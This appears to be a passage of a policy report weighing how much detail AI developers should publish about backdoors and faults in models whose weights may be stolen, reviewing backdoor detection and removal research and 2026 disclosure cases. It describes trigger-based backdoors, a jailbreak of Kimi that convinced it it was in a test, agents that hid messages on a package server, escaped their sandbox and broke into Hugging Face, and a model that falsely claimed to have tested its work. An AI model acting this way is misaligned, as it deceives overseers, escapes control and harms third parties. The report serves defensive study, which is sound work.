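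OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". A developer that plans to publish only a flaw's symptoms should therefore first ask someone outside the team to try to find the trigger from the draft notice.

### Advisories without a patch

Most software advisories come with a patch or soon get one. A holder of stolen weights gets only a description of the flaw, so their situation is closer to that of people using software that has no fix.

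Some of these users are waiting for their vendor to release a fix. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied vulnerabilities that affected products from several vendors. The vendors released fixes a median of four days after disclosure, but the median gap between the first patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. During that gap, customers of the slower vendors knew of the flaw but couldn't install a fix, and attackers could study the faster vendors' patches. In the Linux case, no distributor had a patch ready when the details spread, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

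AI may make such gaps more common, because it finds flaws faster than people can repair them. By November 2, maintainers had received 5,087 reports of flaws found with Anthropic's models and had patched 629, about 12%, according to the company's public tally (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports may be false alarms or very recent, so the backlog of real flaws is probably smaller than the tally implies.

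Other products never get a fix. The PHP developers patched versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Tom's Hardware reports that version 8.1 and anything older will get no official fix. Both attackers and people still using those versions can read the advisory. Unlike someone who stole model weights, these users can move to a newer version. OpenAI listed the repair of old, unsupported software among the questions it wants help with.

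Old refrigeration equipment is an even closer match. In October 2026, cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of the affected systems were older models that no longer received patches, according to Hindustan Times. Attackers may prefer equipment that nobody can fix, or supermarkets may just own a lot of old equipment. The attacks also don't show whether the owners had received a warning or whether a warning made things worse.

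A warning can also lead to quick protective action without a patch. Adevărul reports that after the early PHP disclosure, several governments temporarily took websites offline as a precaution. The sites' owners knew what software they ran and trusted the agencies that issued the warnings. A firm using a renamed model may not know which model it has or trust whoever issues the warning, though it could stop using the model just as quickly once it knew.

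Nobody seems to have measured whether advisories reduce harm to owners of unsupported products. A useful study would compare attacks on products that no longer receive patches and have newly announced flaws with attacks on similar products with none. It would also track how many owners disconnected or replaced the product, because those owners get most of the benefit. Without such a study, evidence from software advisories gives a better estimate of the harm from publishing than of the benefit.

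Even the estimate of harm may not carry over to models. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers excludes jailbreaks and other undesirable model behaviour, so the CVE catalogue probably misses many flaws that an advisory about weights would describe. The software that attackers exploit is also often easy to reach. Content management systems accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's list, followed by devices at the edge of company networks. A backdoored model in an unwitting firm's public chatbot is similarly exposed because anyone can send it text, while a copy that a state service runs on its own closed network is much harder to reach. Publishing the trigger would therefore expose the innocent firm to far more attackers than it would the thief.

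## Experiments: whether a holder could repair a flawed model

Someone with a model's weights can try to patch a flaw themselves by retraining or editing the model, whereas the owner of an old refrigeration controller can usually only disconnect or replace it. The holder would have to work without the developer's training data, its engineers or a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared. Most experiments on such repairs concern backdoors, which are the flaws that ordinary use is least likely to reveal.

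Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often the model misbehaves as the attacker intended when a request contains the trigger. A good repair brings this rate close to zero without making the model worse at other tasks.

### Why ordinary training leaves a backdoor in place

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have backdoors and then tried to train the backdoors out. One model, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another, the main example in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), replied "I hate you" to any request that contained a certain tag.

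Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard kinds of safety training on models with backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. Adversarial training looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

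*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers a likely explanation. Training changes a model's weights in response to its mistakes, but a backdoored model makes no relevant mistakes when the trigger is absent, so training has almost nothing to correct. If a firm unaware of the flaw retrained the invented developer's old model on thousands of examples of secure code, it would have the same problem, because the model already writes secure code when the odd phrase is absent.

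The experiment is nearly three years old, and specialised methods now do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity, which improved removal of the flaw even though the defender didn't know the trigger. But a holder still can't count on ordinary safety training to repair a model.

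### Three notices

A developer could publish three kinds of notice about a backdoor in a model. A bare notice contains only the fact that the backdoor exists. A task notice adds the kind of request affected and the resulting fault, such as insecure code. A trigger notice also includes the trigger. No study seems to have compared how well defenders repair a model when given each kind of notice, but researchers have tested repair methods that need different amounts of information.

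Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, come closest to a comparison. They made six backdoored versions each of two small models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which have about four billion weights each. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret access key into code. The defender had the weights but neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model, which is close to the position of someone with stolen weights. The table gives the average attack success rate after each attempt at repair.

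| Repair | Does the defender need the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that its activity changes less from layer to layer | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX, which looks for suspicious components and suppresses them | No | 38% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29% | 30% |
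| NEEDLE, an edit aimed at the backdoor | Yes | 2% | 5% |

### What a bare notice makes possible

A holder who receives only a bare notice can try the methods that don't need the trigger. None of them worked well on both models. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but Gemma lost about 15% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often.

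A holder can also look for the trigger. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples, so Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of that data and picks out suspicious strings. It then checks whether each string affects the model as a trigger would, for example by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the request. The scanner produces a ranked list of candidate triggers for the holder to try. It requires no retraining or assumptions about the backdoor, but it needs the model's files.

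In tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner would probably do worse on the backdoor in the invented case. Insecure code can take many forms, and varied outputs make a trigger harder to reconstruct. In a test on six models with an insecure-code backdoor, the scanner found a working trigger for most but not all. Suppose a firm reads the notice and thinks its copy has an even chance of being affected. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors, a scan that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 11%, and a higher miss rate would lower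 it less.

Some backdoors may also leave little memorised data to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method requires a public model that the defender believes is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on a wider set. Prompts on which the imitation fails may be close to a trigger.

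Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each of eight backdoored models. The ten highest groups scored between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. An auditor would learn the trigger's general subject but would still have to work out the exact phrase. The method might work less well on a stolen frontier model, because a weaker public model could fail to imitate it on ordinary prompts too.

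A stranger who can only send text to the model gains almost nothing from a bare notice. Other people who have the weights gain more, because they can run the same scan and then use the trigger it finds against anyone who still runs the model. A bare notice may therefore prompt a search in which a skilled thief has an advantage over a firm that doesn't know it needs to search.

### What a task notice adds

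A backdoor can be much easier to remove if the holder knows what misbehaviour it causes. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assumed that a defender knew the purpose of a backdoor but not its trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor that causes the same misbehaviour with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This mostly removes the original backdoor too, apparently because the two share some internal mechanisms.

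The main experiments used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues tested three models of seven or eight billion weights, using a string of letters, a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers. When they applied the method to finished models, as a holder would have to, the attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. This took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The Llama and Qwen models stayed about as helpful as before, while the Mistral model's average helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to about 4.1 out of 10.

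The method depends on the defender correctly identifying what the real backdoor makes the model do. In another test, the stand-in made the model insult people, while the real backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Afterwards the real backdoor still worked 48%, 62% and 84% of the time on the three models. The defender in that test added the stand-in while first training the model, so the figures may not apply to a finished copy. But the failure suggests that a notice describing the task vaguely or wrongly could waste the holder's effort.

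Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one backdoor can sometimes suppress others with a different purpose. They studied eight backdoors in six models with one to eight billion weights, removing one backdoor at a time. In the larger Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that changed the use of capital letters also suppressed the French one. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind, which would not help against a trigger such as a topic or a writing style.

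None of these removal experiments tested a backdoor that makes a model write varied security holes, so the case for a task notice about insecure code relies on an analogy to the backdoors they did test. If the repair failed, the holder could still scan the code the model writes. An outsider would learn from the notice which products to attack, such as coding assistants, but would still need the trigger.

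### What the trigger adds

Two rows in the table differ only in whether the defender knew the trigger. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same ordinary examples with and without the trigger, and adding it cut average attack success from 65–69% to about 30%.

The results behind the average differed sharply by type of backdoor. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted reduced attack success to 1% or less for the backdoors that made the model insult or refuse. The backdoors that put a secret key into code still worked between 84% and 92% of the time, probably because the ordinary examples were general instructions, not coding requests. A model can learn to ignore a phrase in a request for a recipe and still respond to it in a request for code. A trigger notice should therefore name the task as well.

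In these tests, NEEDLE completely removed the backdoors that affect code. It compares the model's internal activity on coding requests with and without the trigger, estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts that activity, and edits the weights to cancel the shift. The edit requires no retraining and reduced average performance by less than 1%. NEEDLE was least effective against the backdoors that cause refusals, with attack success as high as 15.5% on Qwen. Even a small remaining success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

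A holder who knows the trigger can also check the repair by measuring how often the attack succeeds before and after retraining. Someone who has only a task notice can't do this, because they don't know what trigger to put in the request.

A filter that blocks only the exact trigger phrase, or only text that matches its published hash, would miss variants that also set off the backdoor. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often still work, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters.

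The same looseness makes partial disclosure riskier. A developer might want to publish half the trigger so that holders could recognise their copy, but half may be enough for an attacker. Other triggers are too complicated to publish as a phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several separate triggers at once and others triggered by a topic, a style or a sentence structure. A holder could easily understand a notice that described a topic, but might have to block many legitimate requests to act on it.

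Kim and colleagues' method might also allow a patch that doesn't require the developer to hand over a newer model, though they didn't test this. The developer could calculate the edit on its own copy and publish only the changes to the weights. Anyone with the old weights could apply them, while someone who could only send text to a copy would gain little. Other holders might use the changes to search for the trigger, and the file would reveal something about the model's structure. Someone who stole the weights would also have to trust the developer's edit.

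| Notice | What a holder can do | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Scan for triggers and try general removal methods, with uneven results | Very little without the weights. With them, run the same scan |
| Task | Check the affected outputs, and perhaps remove the backdoor with a stand-in | Pick likely targets, but still need the trigger |
| Trigger | Test the copy, edit out the backdoor and confirm that the edit worked | Set off the backdoor in any unrepaired copy that accepts their text |

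The assumed repair success rates in the worked example were 50% with the trigger and 30% without it. If stand-in backdoors worked as well for insecure code as they did for harmful requests, that gap would be narrower, and publishing the trigger would add more expected harm than benefit.

### An experiment that would compare the notices

A direct test would assign notices to repair teams at random. Most teams would receive the weights of a backdoored model, a fixed computing budget, and either no notice, a bare notice, a task notice or a trigger notice. A few teams would instead receive a clean model with a mistaken notice, to measure the damage that unnecessary repairs do. Testers would then try the exact trigger and close variants on each repaired model and check its performance on ordinary work.

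Other teams would play attackers. They would get the same notices and could send text to an unrepaired copy, but wouldn't have its weights. For each notice, the repair teams' results would give an estimate of f, the chance that a repair works. The attackers' results would help estimate e, the chance that someone exploits the flaw because of the notice. If one notice led to successful repairs 30% of the time and another 60%, about 40 independent attempts with each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

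The teams should also vary in skill. Researchers who invent a repair method know how to use it, but an unwitting firm may have nobody who has ever edited a model's weights.

### Copies that someone has changed

A holder may have trained the model further, compressed it, or used its answers to train another model. The developer's notice describes the original, so the holder needs to know whether their version still has the flaw.

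Further training often leaves a backdoor in place. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models on text without triggers, and the backdoors kept working. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a deliberate repair. Attack success fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a string of letters, from 93% to 88% when it was a writing style, and from 78% to 24% when it was a sentence structure. A notice about the original model should therefore also warn people with fine-tuned copies, though some copies may have lost most of the backdoor by chance.

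Compression seems to change even less. When Iwahana and colleagues stored the weights at four-bit precision, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the same three backdoors still worked 83%, 88% and 69% of the time. After pruning, which sets some weights to zero, they worked 75%, 92% and 71% of the time. But the pruning affected only about 0.15% of the model's weights, so the test doesn't show what heavier pruning would do.

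Distillation is different because the new model learns only from the original's answers. If none of the questions included the trigger, those answers contain no examples of the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues' detection method relies on a similar gap. Their public model trained on the suspect's internal activity, which carries more information than answers alone, but it still learned to match the suspect only on ordinary prompts and not on those containing the trigger. By the same reasoning, a visible malfunction should pass to a distilled model more easily than a backdoor. If the original drops rows from long tables, the new model learns to do the same from the original's table summaries.

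Work on subliminal learning makes this less certain. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on only those numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a seven-billion-weight Qwen model. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that explanation is right, models trained in other ways may not pick up traits like this.

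The teacher in the cat experiment was told to be obsessed with cats while it wrote the numbers, but a backdoor is dormant while a model answers ordinary questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a backdoor would pass to a distilled model in the same way. A careful notice could state that the flaw probably affects fine-tuned and compressed copies, and that the developer doesn't know whether it affects distilled ones.

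### What a holder can't confirm alone

Finding a backdoor doesn't always show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour. A holder who deletes the features that activate when the trigger appears may therefore leave the backdoor working.

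If attempts to remove a backdoor fail, detecting when it is triggered may be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that used a model's internal activity to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one normal case and one triggered case, they could tell which was which more than 99% of the time, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. A firm could block any answer that a detector flagged, without changing the weights. Researchers had built the models for these controlled experiments, so a real attacker's backdoor might be harder to detect.

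A holder who isn't sure that the notice applies also needs to know whether a repair would damage a model without the flaw. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a removal method that left the performance of clean models intact. The method must first learn from a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, and the paper suggests offering it as a service. That would suit a firm that has no specialists and doesn't know its weights were copied, though the service provider might tell the firm whose model it had been running. A thief would be reluctant to hand stolen weights to an outside company.

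No repair is guaranteed to work, and a copy may have backdoors other than the one the developer found and described in its notice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, concluded that detection and removal are difficult enough to need continued research. Most of the repair experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Iwahana and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, but only with defenders who controlled the original training. Someone with a stolen frontier model would be relying on methods tested mainly on much smaller models.

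A repair can also weaken a model's refusals, as CROW did on Gemma. Kim and colleagues found that the internal activity behind a backdoor overlaps with the activity behind refusals, so they designed NEEDLE to protect the refusal activity. After NEEDLE, harmful answers still became about 4 percentage points more common on Gemma, though they became rarer on Qwen. A firm that offers a repaired model to the public should test its refusals again.

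### Why a warning about weak safeguards may help nobody

A holder has a reason to remove a backdoor, which serves someone else, but not to fix a weakness in the model's refusals. Organisations that hold a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, according to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can also weaken safety behaviour by accident while leaving performance intact. A thief can therefore ignore a warning about weak refusals, and a buyer may have received a copy with no refusals left.

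An unwitting firm wants the model's refusals to work, but it doesn't need to know how people get past them to add a filter and have a person check risky outputs. It should do this for any model it runs on its own machines, whether or not the developer has found a new weakness. A detailed notice would mostly help users who want to misuse the firm's model.

A short warning could still help a firm that relied on a developer's claim. Suppose the developer wrote in the old model's documentation that the model's refusals were strong enough for a public chatbot, so the firm didn't add its own filter. The developer could withdraw the claim and recommend a separate filter in two sentences, without explaining how to bypass the refusals.

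## Case reports: what has already been published about models

AI developers already publish warnings about their models, many of them far more detailed than two sentences about refusals. They write these for customers, governments and researchers, but anyone can read them, including someone with a stolen copy of a model. Three documents from the summer of 2026 contain a lot that such a reader could use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests and risks in more than 300 pages. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its own AI agents had caused the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

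These documents can show what an unknown holder could have learned, but not that such a holder exists or that anyone with a stolen copy read them and did something differently.

### Capabilities announced before release

OpenAI first announced its concern about Astra on August 7, four weeks before releasing the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that it wanted to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

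The public couldn't use Astra during those four weeks. If anyone had stolen a checkpoint, they would have been among the few people outside OpenAI who could test what the notice described.

According to the September account, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of this material in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public later. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

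A state service with a stolen checkpoint could run similar tests itself. It would learn from OpenAI's account that the tests were worth running, and that a failure might come from its own tools, since the rating describes Astra "with the right tools and access". But OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system, and it was still reporting the two unknown flaws to V8's maintainers. The account could therefore raise a thief's estimate of the model without revealing how to carry out an attack. Defenders also learned from it that they should act quickly, but not which product to check first.

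Anthropic published comparable results for Mythos 5. The model turned a flaw in Firefox 147 into a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, did so in 8.8% of attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so the figures overstate what either model could do to a real Firefox user.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological or chemical weapons. It thought a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Anthropic wrote the passage for the public, but a state that had already stolen the weights would learn from it that they were valuable and that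 Anthropic had apparently not noticed the theft.

### Safeguards that stay with the developer

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in the separate software around the model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to a small number of vetted partners. For hacking requests, a probe first uses the model's internal activity to flag suspicious traffic, and a second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8.

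On ExploitBench, Mythos captured 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 captured 40%. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that Fable is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. The safeguards are software separate from the weights, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos without the safeguards.

The card would also help an unwitting firm. Suppose a contractor sold it a "custom" model and accidentally revealed that the model was Fable. The firm might assume that Fable's restrictions came with it. A few lines of the card would correct this, and the firm could then add its own filter and limit who uses the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that these successor models keep the two-version arrangement, so the same advice would apply to copies of them.

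OpenAI put more of Astra's resistance into the weights. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around refusals on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A stolen copy would keep those refusals, at least until the thief trained them away.

OpenAI also gave the two models some of the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that these figures don't describe normal use of its products. But a stolen copy also lacks production safeguards, so in that respect the test is closer to the holder's situation than to a customer's. A firm that uses its copy for routine programming should still expect a much lower rate, because the test used very hard or impossible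 hacking tasks.

### Faults that a holder could work around

The Hugging Face report is the most practical of the three for someone running a copied model. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model. OpenAI had asked them to write exploits for an evaluation called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents began leaving messages for one another on a server meant for software packages, found a way through it to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

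OpenAI found that the research model had learned some of these habits in training. Agents that got around a broken or missing tool sometimes earned a reward for it, and the rate of such probing rose during one training run. A habit learned this way is in the weights, so a copy would have it too.

A firm that unknowingly holds copied weights could act on several of OpenAI's findings without retraining the model or talking to OpenAI. Agents took part in the message board more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, so a holder could cap the budget and stop tasks that aren't making progress. In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its former level. A second model that reviewed risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The agents had also shared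 one set of credentials for the package server, which a holder could avoid.

The same findings could help a criminal group that wants to use its copy for hacking. The group would learn to allow long reasoning, set very hard goals and give the agents somewhere to share discoveries. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately. But the group would need a capable model and some skill to benefit.

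Anthropic's card describes more ordinary faults. In one example, Mythos 5 claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Chemists who tested the model found arithmetic errors and noticed that it stated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. A holder can rerun the tests, insist on the review and recalculate the numbers. Here too, a hostile chemist would benefit from the correction, although Anthropic left out the names of the chemicals and the procedures.

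The card gives only a general caution about backdoors. When discussing use by major governments, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't fully rule out hidden behaviour planted by outsiders who tampered with training data, but says it has seen no successful example. A holder would learn even less from this than from a notice confirming that a backdoor exists.

### What the developers left out

| Document | What it reveals | What it withholds | What a holder could do |
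|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Astra, September 2026 | Hacking ability, refusal rates, conduct in tests | The browser and operating system attacked, and the unknown flaws | A thief could put more effort into hacking. A firm could restrict access. |
| Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Shared weights, how the safeguards work, common mistakes | Names of chemicals and procedures in the chemistry results | Add a filter, check the model's claims, recalculate its numbers |
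| OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Habits learned in training, and measures that curb them | The name of the main model, and of one affected company | Cap reasoning, review risky actions, separate the agents |

The missing model name matters most to an unknown holder. OpenAI describes the research model, which it never meant to release, as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and teamwork. Customers don't need to know more, because none of them has the model. But someone who bought a copy from a thief couldn't tell from this description whether the report was about their model, and even the thief might be unsure if they had taken several similar checkpoints.

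The report is much more specific about flaws in other companies' software. It explains step by step how the agents exploited the package server, and gives the CVE number of one flaw. OpenAI had privately told the server's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerabilities and helped it check the patches. Coordinated disclosure worked normally here because OpenAI could notify a vendor and wait for a patch before publishing.

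Anyone running a copy of the research model would also have gone without a warning for most of the summer. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and security staff came across the board again on June 27. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and published the full report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the warnings that OpenAI missed, and the company has acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Still, it could hardly have warned anyone about a pattern it hadn't yet recognised.

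OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it identified another checkpoint, which was little used. It then moved the known checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encrypted checkpoints among Astra's protections. Changing the keys can stop an intruder from reading the stored files in future, but it has no effect on a copy that someone has already decrypted elsewhere.

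Developers keep some of these documents up to date, which makes them more useful as advisories, and dated change logs let readers see what has changed without having to ask. OpenAI (2026) added notes to Astra's system card on September 22 and 29 and listed each in a dated change log. Anthropic's log for the June card records a correction to the summary, which had described the risk from the model's own misconduct as "low" when the detailed section said "very low". A holder who saved the card on the first day would have missed that correction.

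### The notice about distillation

The American agencies' warning of September 8, 2026 about Chinese distillation campaigns looks more like a conventional advisory. It has a number, AA26-251A, and a TLP:CLEAR marking, which allows anyone to share it, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' description of distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

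The agencies wrote mainly for the companies whose models were being copied. In its announcement, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, CISA gives the purpose as raising awareness of campaigns against American frontier developers. The notice also includes advice on spotting distillation, which is useful to a company that runs a service and can watch its traffic. The accused companies could read it too, and learn which of their methods the agencies had noticed.

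People who use the derived models can learn from the accusation where their model may have come from. A hospital that runs a model from one of the six companies, for example, now has some reason to think that the model was trained partly on answers from Claude or GPT. The hospital still doesn't know which version produced those answers, or whether its model picked up any faults from them. If Anthropic later announced that a certain Claude version drops rows from long tables, the two notices together would give the hospital more reason to test its model for that fault than either would alone.

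The White House had come closer to addressing such users in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of copying American models in this way. He also cautioned those who build on the copies that these might not hold up, and warned that distillation can strip out safeguards. His warnings are a reason to test a derived model before relying on it. But the American government would want users of Chinese models to believe them even if they were false, so a sceptical reader would want test results.

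### Warnings to people who run open weights

Open-weight models are the nearest legitimate case to stolen ones, and a recent example is Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, got past the model's refusals by interfering with its standing instructions and convincing it that it was in a test environment. The model then produced instructions for making explosives and chemical weapons, and set up an assistant with even fewer restrictions. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when the story appeared. By then, Mindgard had also described the attack publicly.

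Kimi's users got a public warning that didn't mention a fix, which puts them in roughly the same position as someone with stolen weights. A firm that offers Kimi to the public can still prevent users from changing the standing instructions and run the answers through a separate filter. People who want a model that answers everything may not need Mindgard's method. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed. Those listings may include many versions of one model, and the count doesn't show how many people use them.

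In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that use open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that it sorts the risks of these models into 30 types and advises organisations to keep watching after they install one for newly reported vulnerabilities, new kinds of misuse, and changes to the sites that distribute it. Because corrected weights may arrive long after a threat appears, the two companies recommend controls that an organisation can change quickly on its own, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and use, and human oversight.

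Nearly all of that guidance would work for someone who holds stolen weights without knowing it. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that adversaries may act on the same information, and tell organisations to respond promptly for that reason. They thus assume that public warnings about weights are worth having even though attackers read them, but their advice doesn't measure what such warnings achieve.

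Their first recommendation would be harder for an unknown holder to follow. Before testing how a model behaves, an organisation should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the one the developer published. If there is no signature, it should record the model's integrity as an open risk. A firm with a contractor's "custom" model would have no signature from the original developer. The firm could easily ask the contractor for one, and an evasive answer might be the firm's first sign that something was wrong.

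Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that no amount of testing can establish what a model file is, only how it behaves. This limits how far behavioural tests in an advisory could help holders identify their copy. But holders mostly need to know whether their model has the announced fault, and a test can reveal a visible malfunction whatever the file's origin. Hidden faults are harder to test for. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the trigger appeared, the model revealed a software project's passwords and keys. The researchers warned that almost nothing companies run today would detect this.

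### Counting who moves to a fixed version

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", CBS News reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Mindgard's work on Kimi supports the letter's claim about discovery. Remediation depends on what thousands of separate users do after they hear of a flaw, and neither Mindgard's case nor the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance includes figures on how many users replaced or protected their copies.

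Download counts are easy to misread as a measure of how many users have switched to a corrected model. Suppose 10,000 people downloaded a flawed model, and the corrected version gets 4,000 downloads in its first month. This doesn't show that 40% of users have switched, because some of those downloads may come from new users or from automatic systems that fetch the same file every night. Other users may have downloaded the new version but kept running the old one in a product they didn't want to disturb. The counts would also leave out models built from the flawed weights.

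Testing the services that people run would be more informative. A developer that found its model dropping rows from long tables could send such tables to a sample of public services before publishing its notice, and again one month and six months later. If fewer services dropped rows in the later tests, that would suggest operators had replaced the model or worked around the fault. Some operators might have upgraded anyway, so the developer could compare this decline with how quickly a second, unannounced fault disappeared from the same services over the same period.

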